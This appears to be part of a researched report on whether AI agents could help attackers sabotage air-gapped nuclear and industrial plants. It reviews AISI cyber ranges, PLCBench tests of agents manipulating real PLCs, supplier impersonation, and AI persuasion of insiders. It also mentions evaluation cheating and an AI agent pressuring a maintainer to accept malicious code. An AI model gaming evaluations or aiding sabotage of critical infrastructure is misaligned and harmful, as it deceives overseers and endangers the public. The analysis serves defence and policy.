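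No AI system crossed an air gap in any of these cases. The scripts in AA26-231A need a network path to the controller, as do the AI agents that researchers have tested against PLCs in laboratories. An air-gapped plant would not have appeared in the attackers' scans, which is probably the clearest practical evidence that air gaps help. However, comparing these victims with nuclear sites exaggerates the benefit, because there are far more shops and water utilities than nuclear plants, and an owner who leaves a PLC on a modem with its default password has probably neglected other defenses too. The attackers also mostly took whatever they found exposed, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do against one isolated plant that they were determined to reach.

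Such an attacker could start with the plant's suppliers. In August 2026 a ransomware group claimed responsibility for leaking nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a company that supplies American water utilities. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that attackers can now give documents like these to an AI model and get tools built for one vendor's equipment. No one has reported a tool made from this leak. If he is right, the same method could give an attacker knowledge of an air-gapped plant and much of a payload, but someone would still have to carry the payload inside.

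## Tests of AI systems against industrial controllers

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems attack industrial equipment when they have a network connection to it. Most of the tests use AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose what to try next. One agent has completed a simulated attack on a control system without human help, and several have held a simulated process in an unsafe state by manipulating a real PLC.

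No agent in these tests had to cross an air gap, because the researchers gave it a network connection to the target before the test began. The results are therefore evidence about what could happen after an air gap is crossed, and mainly about the third requirement, a payload that works on site.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that malware crosses a plant's air gap in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and that an AI agent inside then succeeds 3 times in 10. An attempt would then do harm 3 times in 10,000. A perfect agent would raise that only to 10 in 10,000, because 999 out of 1,000 attempts would still fail to cross the gap. Better agents would matter more where malware crosses more often, including where AI helps it cross.

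### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for evaluating attackers or defenders. One range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Another, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate office network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

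In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the office range in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of that range, so, as AISI points out, the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking control systems.

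A newer version of the same model did better within weeks, completing Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was the first model to complete both ranges. With only ten attempts, its true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

AISI describes its ranges as small networks in which the attacker already has initial access. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. The lack of a penalty probably matters most for a nuclear plant, where an agent probing an isolated control network should be easy to notice if anyone is monitoring the network.

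The tests may also understate what the models can do because AISI limited each attempt at a range to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that fixed limits can increasingly understate ability as models advance. A state that wanted to attack a particular plant could use many more tokens than a routine test allows.

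A pass can also overstate an agent's skill if the agent exploited a flaw in the test. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The cheating may or may not have affected the Cooling Tower runs.

### Harder office networks and developers' ratings

AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive research and contains no industrial controllers. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a route to the target.

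In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

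Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in a router's configuration let these models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge. AISI's range had automated defenses but no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

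The router mistake left a route into the network that nobody intended, even though AISI had professional help with the design and the NCSC helped to review the security architecture. People working on the networks at Davis-Besse and Hatch were also mistaken about how those networks were connected. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models that start outside the network as well as inside. These tests will show more about how agents get into a network, but they will not test an air gap, because a network that an outsider can attack remotely is still connected.

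Zero Energy is probably most relevant to the first requirement, knowledge of the plant. An agent that can take over a well-protected office network could steal the plant documents kept there without crossing the air gap.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the next level, "Critical", in September 2026. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, the rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

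An outside test had more mixed results. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra with OpenAI, set it 226 challenges against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, and that it had no success against "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Critical rating, because testers use "hardened" for different levels of protection. On a separate set of tasks, Astra scored 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. If that score reflects how well a model avoids detection on a real network, Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but hardly any better at staying hidden, and a saboteur in a monitored plant would need to do both.

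The ratings cover skill with software. A Critical rating does not mean that a model knows what happens to a pump when a valve closes, or that it can reach a computer with no network connection. The ratings also describe what a model can do, which may be more than its developer lets customers do with it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. OpenAI says that in its own tests, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests that try to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about 1 request in 12, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep asking until OpenAI notices him.

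### What happens after an agent reaches a PLC

An agent that can write to a controller may still do no physical harm. It may change a value that has no effect on the process, or the control program may overwrite the change a moment later. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents that start with a network connection achieve a lasting physical effect.

The tests used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. Each ran a real control program, but a computer simulated the equipment it controlled. The four simulated processes were a tank that must not overfill, a heater, a vessel with a level and a temperature to control, and a set of four connected tanks. Five AI models each tried every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

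The researchers gave each agent the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and a limited view of the process. They did not reveal how to communicate with the controller, which of its stored values mattered or how its program worked. Each agent had 100 actions and one hour to hold the process in the target condition for 30 consecutive seconds. Success was determined by applying fixed rules to independent records, so an agent could not pass by claiming it had succeeded.

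| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Got a valid reading from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31.3 percent. In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller, and in another 62 it changed a relevant value but could not sustain the effect. Almost no runs failed between those two points, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

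The unfamiliar communication methods accounted for many of the early failures. Agents got a valid reading in all 60 runs from one of the PLCs, a Siemens S7-300, which belongs to a family that Stuxnet also attacked, but in only 12 of 60 from the Mitsubishi controller. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol, agents got as far as changing a relevant value in every run. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an obscure interface slows an attacker but shouldn't count as a lasting barrier. This seems right, particularly because the strongest model already got past the obscure interfaces most of the time.

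That model, GPT 5.5, accounted for 38 of the 75 successes and sustained the objective at least once in all 16 combinations of PLC and process. The next best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15 of its 48 runs. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts for only 9 of the 16 combinations. Failed attempts matter less to an attacker on a connected network, who can try again, than to one who has waited months for somebody to carry malware into a plant and may not get another chance.

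PLCBench provides less evidence on the fourth requirement, producing an effect that safety systems do not stop. The harmful conditions often began just inside the limits at which the controller would intervene. In the heater process, for example, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130 °C, while the protective trip acted only above 135 °C. Those protections ran on the same controller that the agent was manipulating, so success in this test is little evidence that an agent could defeat a reactor's separate, hardwired trip. The experiment also included no operators who might notice the problem, and it did not measure equipment damage.

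### A test with real machinery

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cybersecurity services, has tested AI agents on physical equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer network. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

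The agents had to get human approval before exploiting a flaw or doing anything with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Booz Allen did not publicly name the two models, and its findings are preliminary. The agents mostly used the equipment's normal commands and default passwords, so a plant that has changed its passwords and restricted those commands should be a harder target.

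Some simple protections worked, at least for a while. One controller initially refused a command to stop, and on one run a local-control setting prevented the agent from starting a motor remotely. This setting works much like the key switch on a PLC. If a person must be at the equipment to change it, an agent with only a network connection cannot do so, however good it is with software. In other cases the models found a different route, so a plant would need this kind of protection on every important piece of equipment.

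Real attackers have so far achieved less with AI than the laboratory agents did. According to Help Net Security, Dragos reported in May that intruders into several Mexican government organizations had used AI models, which mapped the networks and identified a water-system interface as a possible route to the controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the controls. This is only one case, but the attackers started outside the control network, as they would at most plants.

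### Feedback and the air gap

PLCBench also tested the effect of letting agents see more of the process. It repeated 90 runs that had used the normal limited view, this time showing the agents additional physical measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes.

The additional information made almost no difference to whether the agents could communicate with the controller and change a relevant value, but runs that got that far achieved a sustained effect more often. With the normal view, 38 of the 86 runs that changed a relevant value achieved a sustained effect (44.2 percent), compared with 57 of 89 with the richer view (64.0 percent). A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100 if the runs were independent, though runs by the same model on the same process are not fully independent.

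Feedback helps with the heater because only five degrees separate the harmful condition from the trip that forces cooling. Someone who can see the temperature can raise the heat a little, wait, and correct the setting if the temperature goes too high. Without that reading, they have to calculate the right setting in advance from an accurate model of the heater.

This matters for isolated plants because an air gap blocks feedback as well as entry. PLCBench did not include runs with no feedback at all, so it can't show how far success would fall without it. But the agents depended on feedback at every stage, including the first, when they worked out how to communicate with the controllers by sending requests and reading the replies.

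In Booz Allen's test, for example, a model edited the wrong version of an operator's screen, detected that the display in the control room had not changed, found the right version and tried again. A payload that had to work unattended would have failed at the first mistake unless its developers had foreseen it.

Attackers can restore some feedback by having people carry USB drives in and out, as GoldenJackal did, but the exchange is slow. GPT 5.5's successful runs in PLCBench took a median of 38 actions. If each action needed a round trip on a drive and each trip took a week, the same work would take almost nine months. It might take less time, since malware could carry out several tests per trip, but it could take much longer if staff rarely use the drive.

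A data diode removes less feedback than an air gap, because plant data still reach the office network. If someone carried malware into a plant with a diode, the malware's developers could break into the office network and watch the production figures to see whether it was working. They would still need someone to carry in any correction. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people who can see detailed process data should not automatically have permission to change the process. A plant with a diode could apply the same caution to the data it sends out, by including only the detail the office needs.

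In the test closest to an attack without feedback, models only wrote plans. Frenos, an industrial security company, gave ten models information about water and power systems and scored their decisions and attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three commercial models produced workable plans in about 90 percent of attempts, but Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, citing an Axios report, puts the full success rates of the three most capable models at 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

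An agent with a live connection could often recover from errors like these, but a fixed plan carried into an isolated plant could not. The lower figures are therefore probably the better guide to an air-gapped target. However, they come from a company that sells security products and are based on supplied information rather than real plants.

### Malware that carries its own model

Stuxnet's developers had no live link to the plant, so they programmed every decision into the payload in advance. An AI model might instead make decisions on site. Malware on an engineering workstation can read the plant's sensor data even when its developers cannot, so a model running on the same computer would have the feedback that the air gap denies to people outside. It could examine the system, test a change and correct its mistakes.

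A capable model on site might notice and adapt to changes like the ones Iran later made to its cascades, which would have defeated Stuxnet's pressure routine. That would weaken one of the less obvious benefits of isolation. PLCBench partly supports this idea, since its agents had to work out which values mattered. But those agents had full access to an AI model running elsewhere, and none of the tests described above ran the model inside an isolated network with no outside connection.

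Computer hardware is the most obvious limit. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters (the numerical values set during training) needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. That is around 200 times the memory of the industrial PLC that Dahm and colleagues described, so the model would have to run on a workstation or server. An old workstation might hold only a much smaller and less capable model.

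An AI model running on an ordinary computer would also be slow. The typical run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At an assumed 10 tokens a second, an ordinary computer would need about 85 days to process that many. This estimate is crude because computers read text faster than they write it, and a task involving one controller could take far fewer tokens. An attacker might also accept the delay, given that Stuxnet waited about a month between attacks. Still, staff could notice a control-room computer working at full capacity for weeks. A plant that installs powerful computers on its protected network to run its own AI tools would remove part of this limit.

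The attacker would also need a copy of the model. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, which an isolated computer can't reach, so an attacker who didn't steal one would have to use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can remove open-weight models' safeguards and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

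The gap looks wider in the industrial tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the open-weight models in AISI's study, achieved a sustained effect in only 5 of its 48 PLCBench runs, even with a live connection. In the Frenos study, the best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of its planning attempts, against about 90 percent for the leading commercial models. The leading open models are large and normally run on data-center hardware, so a version small enough for a plant's workstation would probably do worse.

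Even a much better model would have to learn about the plant by experimenting on it. PLCBench reset the controller after every run, and its tanks and heaters were simulated, so nothing could break. In a working plant, a wrong guess might trip the safety system and lead investigators to the malware, as the attackers' mistake did in the Triton case. If Langner is right that Stuxnet's developers had a test facility, they could make their mistakes there, where no operator at Natanz would see them.

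A built-in model would also be harder to control, because the attacker could not stop it if his aims changed or check whether it had interpreted them correctly. A state that wanted quiet, limited damage might prefer a fixed, thoroughly tested payload. An attacker who knew little about the plant and did not mind being caught would have more reason to risk using a model.

Plants can use ordinary defenses against this kind of malware. A file of many gigabytes should attract attention at a scanning kiosk, where a small infected project file might not. Restricting workstations to approved programs would stop the model from running unless the malware first bypassed that restriction. A key switch that blocks reprogramming should work as well against a model as against a simpler payload, although the model might still change values the existing program uses.

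## Expert judgement on AI and the people who have access

Nobody has published a test of an AI system against the isolated controls of a nuclear plant, partly because of secrecy. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that companies struggle to design such tests because much of the information about nuclear security is sensitive or classified. Whether air gaps and guards will hold against AI is therefore a matter of expert judgement for now, and few people are expert in both AI and nuclear security.

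Much of the published opinion also comes from the same few meetings. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organization, held online workshops for nuclear security experts and AI developers in July and October 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) sets out the results. The Forum's update draws on the same workshops, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. The workshops also took place before an AI model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a control system in 2026. The experts' views on AI's skill with code may therefore be out of date, though their views on gates and guards should be much less so.

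### Why the barriers might hold

The Forum argues that lack of access stops would-be attackers more than lack of knowledge does. Someone who wants to build a crude nuclear device mainly lacks the material, and someone who wants to cause a release of radiation has to reach critical systems inside a plant. The Forum therefore judges that physical barriers and mature security rules "substantially mitigate" the risks from AI, and says they do so to a lesser degree in biology and ordinary cybersecurity.

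Case Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The experts they consulted generally expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning. Case Lackner and Kara write that for the highest-risk facilities, "physical access is likely to be necessary to complete the attack".

In an analysis that followed its 2015 report and includes data from early 2024, Chatham House sees "only a small possibility" that a cyberattack would cause a meltdown or a significant release of radiation, because plants have redundant safety features such as backup cooling. It considers the more realistic worst cases to be a reactor shutdown, or trouble controlling stored nuclear material if a plant loses outside power for cooling.

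Together these arguments make a good case. Software can't carry a drive through a gate, and if a person does, the malware still has to cause an effect that separate equipment doesn't stop.

But the argument from physical access is stronger for theft than for sabotage. A thief has to carry plutonium past the guards, while a saboteur only needs someone to bring in a file, and the people who brought it into Natanz probably had permission to be there. The Vienna meetings considered only theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage bad enough to harm people, generally beyond the site. Because they left out broken equipment and lost output, they provide little guidance on whether AI could help repeat something like Stuxnet. Chatham House's "small possibility" is not a measured probability, and its argument depends on the backups failing independently, which is less certain where they share software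 or a maintenance laptop.

### How much plants should publish

Access may be the main obstacle, but the Forum says that nuclear security also depends partly on keeping attackers from learning how a particular site protects itself. AI could weaken this secrecy without anyone stealing information. Case Lackner and Kara note that license applications, environmental studies and court cases already contain more information about plants than most people could use, much of it too technical for them. A model could combine these documents with satellite images, guess at redacted passages, or draw on documents about another plant of the same design.

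Some of the experts doubted that this is new, because older software could also search large amounts of data. They may be right about searching, but drawing a correct engineering conclusion from thousands of pages is harder, and nobody has published measurements of how well current models do this for nuclear plants.

The Forum suggests that developers could remove some information from their models or add filters that flag suspicious requests, or that the nuclear sector could publish less. It says that removing information from models is still an open research question. Removal and filters also do little about open-weight models, because users can disable the safeguards and feed in the documents themselves.

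For that reason, Case Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Forum likewise suggests that testing and strengthening nuclear sites may deserve more attention than limiting what AI models can do. This conclusion suits AI companies, and an AI industry body paid for the workshops behind both documents. It is probably right about open-weight models, which developers cannot recall, but it is a weaker excuse for companies that run the most capable models on their own servers, because they can see and refuse requests.

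Publishing less would also make it harder for plants to learn from each other's incidents. They can learn from those at Hatch and Davis-Besse because the American regulator published the details. A sensible compromise would be to keep publishing what went wrong while withholding the layouts, equipment models and settings that an attacker would need. Documents that are already public will remain available, so new restrictions would protect new reactors and modified systems more than old ones.

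### What officials have predicted

Official warnings about AI and nuclear plants tend to be narrower than the headlines about them. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that, according to the register, AI can make cyberattacks on civil nuclear sites faster and easier to attempt by automating them. The 2025 edition listed cyberattacks and conventional attacks on nuclear sites separately, but the 2026 edition combines them under threats from states.

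The scenario in the government's register is fairly mild. The energy company EDF has an interest in reassuring the public, but it was quoting the register when it pointed out to Pashby that the disruption "is not a direct result of the attack" and lasts until investigators have shown that the critical systems are unaffected. An earlier edition, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, assumed a controlled shutdown as a protective measure.

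This kind of disruption doesn't require anyone to cross the air gap. If AI makes break-ins to nuclear companies' office networks more common, operators will more often have to decide whether to stop a reactor while they check its controls. The small British generator that was offline for four days in 2026 may have been an example of such a stoppage. The public version of the register omits the most sensitive risks, so it doesn't show that the government has ruled out anything worse.

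In *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, Milmo (2026) reports a forecast from the NCSC's annual review for 2026 that somebody will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The article mentions power stations, but the forecast covers every critical sector, including health, food and finance, so a single attack on a hospital's booking system could fulfil it.

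The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, has warned that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defense institute. Isolated plants have plenty of such technology. But large-scale attacks depend on reaching many victims with little effort, and an attacker would need a separate way into each isolated plant.

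In June 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported what it presented as an IAEA warning about AI. Fuming Jiang, who directs the agency's office of safety and security coordination, said, "There has been hacking of nuclear power plants", but he doesn't mention AI in the quoted remarks. The quoted remarks on AI by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, are about reactor design and the IAEA's own inspections. The predictions of faster reconnaissance and adaptive malware are in NDTV's words. Jiang's statement is consistent with the known incidents, in which deliberate intruders got no further than office computers.

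These officials mostly expect more attacks by a wider range of people, as does Dragos in its paper for Britain's nuclear regulator. None of the forecasts includes a probability that malware will reach isolated nuclear controls. The forecasts give nuclear companies good reason to secure their office networks, but they are weak evidence about whether malware will cross the air gap.

### Persuading someone with access

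Rob Demain, who runs the British security company e2e-assure, told Pashby that planners now assume "the attacker may already have a way in". He said someone with legitimate access can do real damage without breaking in. Demain sells security services, but his point would hold even without AI. A plant has to let in staff, contractors and deliveries every day, so an attacker with no physical presence may be able to act through someone who has access.

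Case Lackner and Kara think a model could help recruit an insider among staff in key roles. The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other universities. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

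The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people moved it by about 5 points, professional canvassers by 7, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

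Several results suggest that this advantage would shrink if the AI were trying to recruit a plant worker. Much of it came from how fast the AI wrote. The AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An attacker's chatbot that posed as a recruiter or an old colleague would probably have to write at that length and pace to be believed. It would then be about as persuasive as a trained debater, which would still greatly help an attacker, who could run many conversations at once and never have to meet anyone.

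The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on a new decision to donate had disappeared after about four and a half months. Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited its agent for Natanz in 2005, two years before the delivery, and an AI recruiter might likewise have to keep someone committed for a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether a series of conversations would prevent the decline.

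The biggest difference is in the stakes. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and could lose at most a pound. A nuclear worker who agrees to sabotage risks prison, and one who doesn't want to talk doesn't have to reply. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI could talk a vetted worker into knowingly helping an attack. AI might help more with finding people who are already in debt or angry at their employer, but the experiment did not test that.

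Approaching many workers at once also makes it more likely that someone will report the attacker. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 worker in 1,000 would agree to help and 1 in 50 would report the approach. If an attacker contacts 100 workers, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one agrees and an 87 percent chance that at least one reports it. If a more persuasive AI doubles the share who agree, the chance that at least one agrees rises to about 18 percent, but the chance of a report stays the same. Plants can therefore defend themselves by making approaches easy to report and never punishing an embarrassed employee who reports late.

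That defense fails if the worker doesn't notice anything wrong. An attacker doesn't have to change the mind of an honest technician who believes that a file came from the usual vendor. In the persuasion experiments, participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05. Plants should have staff confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, such as a telephone number already on file, rather than rely on them to sense a lie.

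AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The test was run with internet access and some safeguards switched off.

Human defenses also depend on having enough staff. Chatham House points to the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russia seized and which now has fewer staff. A small staff has more trouble keeping track of visitors, and a cyberattack could distract them while someone enters without permission. An AI system might not need to persuade anyone there if whoever operates the system already has people nearby.

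### Posing as a supplier

Attackers could probably get in more easily through suppliers than through a plant's own staff. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) examined this route in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, which followed a VCDNP workshop held with 23 experts in January 2025 and funded by the Canadian foreign ministry. They think AI could help an attacker pass as a trusted supplier by producing false test results and certificates, convincing emails, and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio).

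They cite a 2024 case in which KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean hacker. He had used deepfake technology to create a false identity and passed video interviews and background checks. KnowBe4 was not a nuclear supplier, and the case does not show that an impostor could get a job at a reactor, where workers have to turn up in person. But a programmer at a company that writes software for a reactor's vendor may never visit the plant, or even the vendor.

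Forged papers are a limited threat to a careful buyer. A plant can catch even a perfect copy of a certificate by asking the laboratory whether it issued one, and can catch a false test result by testing the part itself. AI makes documents and faces easier to fake, so plants should rely less on them and more on independent checks.

Those checks don't help if an attacker has broken into a genuine supplier's network. The laboratory will confirm the certificate, and the update will come from the right company with the right signature. AI models have become much better at taking over office networks, so this is probably the most worrying way for an attacker to use AI to get into an isolated plant. Stuxnet's attackers also went through suppliers, although they infected engineers' computers rather than products on sale. The attacker still has to wait for the plant to install the product, and the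 plant's own testing may catch the change.

AI products bring their own supplier risk. Case Lackner and Zarka note that a plant buying one has to trust its training data as well as its code, and that nobody can fully inspect how it reaches its answers. The NCSC judges that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure will almost certainly give attackers more to exploit. Case Lackner and Zarka want humans to keep authority over decisions at nuclear sites. This is a sensible precaution, but it is less useful if the operator relies only on the AI system for information.

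### Can defenders gain more from AI?

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at Surrey University, thinks the outcome depends on who gets the best models. "AI can help people find these flaws and patch them," he told Milmo, but without access "the bad guys will beat them to it". AI companies have given some organizations early access to their strongest models for this purpose. Horne blames flaws that organizations have "tolerated for far too long" and could have fixed without AI.

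The argument is convincing for office networks, where a company can install a fix quickly. It is weaker for industrial controls, where a fix can take weeks to install and an attacker with a similar AI model can find the same flaw in the meantime. At an isolated plant, the air gap gives defenders some of the time they need to install the fix, so the two protections work well together.

Defenders have a better opportunity in checking what comes into the plant, especially the PLC programs that a scanning kiosk can't rebuild. An AI model might be able to compare a program's new version with the old one, describe every change, and flag any that the vendor's notes don't explain. The plant's engineers know what the program is supposed to do and can hold the file for days while they investigate, whereas the attacker has to get everything right without seeing the check.

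Nobody has published results from such a system at a nuclear site. It might miss a harmful change in one number that looks like an ordinary adjustment, or raise so many false alarms that engineers stop reading them. If it runs on an outside company's servers, the plant has to send out the programs and drawings it is trying to keep from attackers. Running a model on the plant's own computers avoids this, although the best models may not be available that way. A plant that does this should keep the model outside the protected network, because malware inside that network could otherwise use the same hardware.

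Case Lackner and Zarka also suggest using AI to detect deepfakes and false credentials and to map weaknesses in the supply chain. Mapping the supply chain may be especially useful, because a plant rarely knows who supplies its suppliers.

They also warn that AI could overload security staff even if very dangerous attacks remain rare. Staff can now ignore most attempts because they are crude. If AI makes many more of them good enough to need investigation, staff may have too little time for a dangerous one. This would affect a plant's office network more than its isolated controls, but the same few people may be responsible for both.

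### The four requirements in turn

AI already makes it easier to acquire *knowledge of the plant*. It can read stolen or public documents faster than a team of engineers could, and it can explain unfamiliar equipment. Its mistakes matter more at an isolated plant, because the attacker may have no way to discover them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plan depends on 20 details and the AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it is about 82 percent. Small improvements in reliability could therefore make a large difference to an attacker who gets only one attempt. But even a more reliable model would lack details that nobody recorded, such as a valve that sticks or a repair that differs from the drawing.

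AI also makes it easier to write a payload that works at the target facility. US agencies have already described attackers using AI to write scripts for common controllers. AI helps less with testing. Stuxnet's developers probably needed real centrifuges and gas to find out what their code would do. An AI model can replace such tests only with a simulation, which is only as good as its data. Existing simulators may be good enough for a standard pump, but an attacker targeting an unusual process would still need equipment, money and time, which favors states over small groups.

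An attacker using AI needs people or suppliers for *a way in*. AI can write the message that deceives a technician or break into the vendor that sends the update, and it can do so against many targets at low cost. But it can't make a technician come to work with the right drive on the right day, or override a guard or a locked port. A state's intelligence service already has recruiters, money and patience, so AI probably adds less to its abilities than to those of a small group, which starts from much further behind.

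AI helps an attacker least in achieving *an effect that safety systems do not stop*. Skill with software is no use against a hardwired trip unless the design has a weakness. Case Lackner and Kara warn that a model might read a plant's own safety analysis and find an unexamined assumption, or a single cause that would disable several systems at once. An attacker who found one might not need to defeat the safety system, because it would not respond to a fault its designers had overlooked. This is a real concern for cooling and for safety systems that run on software. But the plant's engineers can give a model the same task, and they have the complete analysis and can inspect the equipment.
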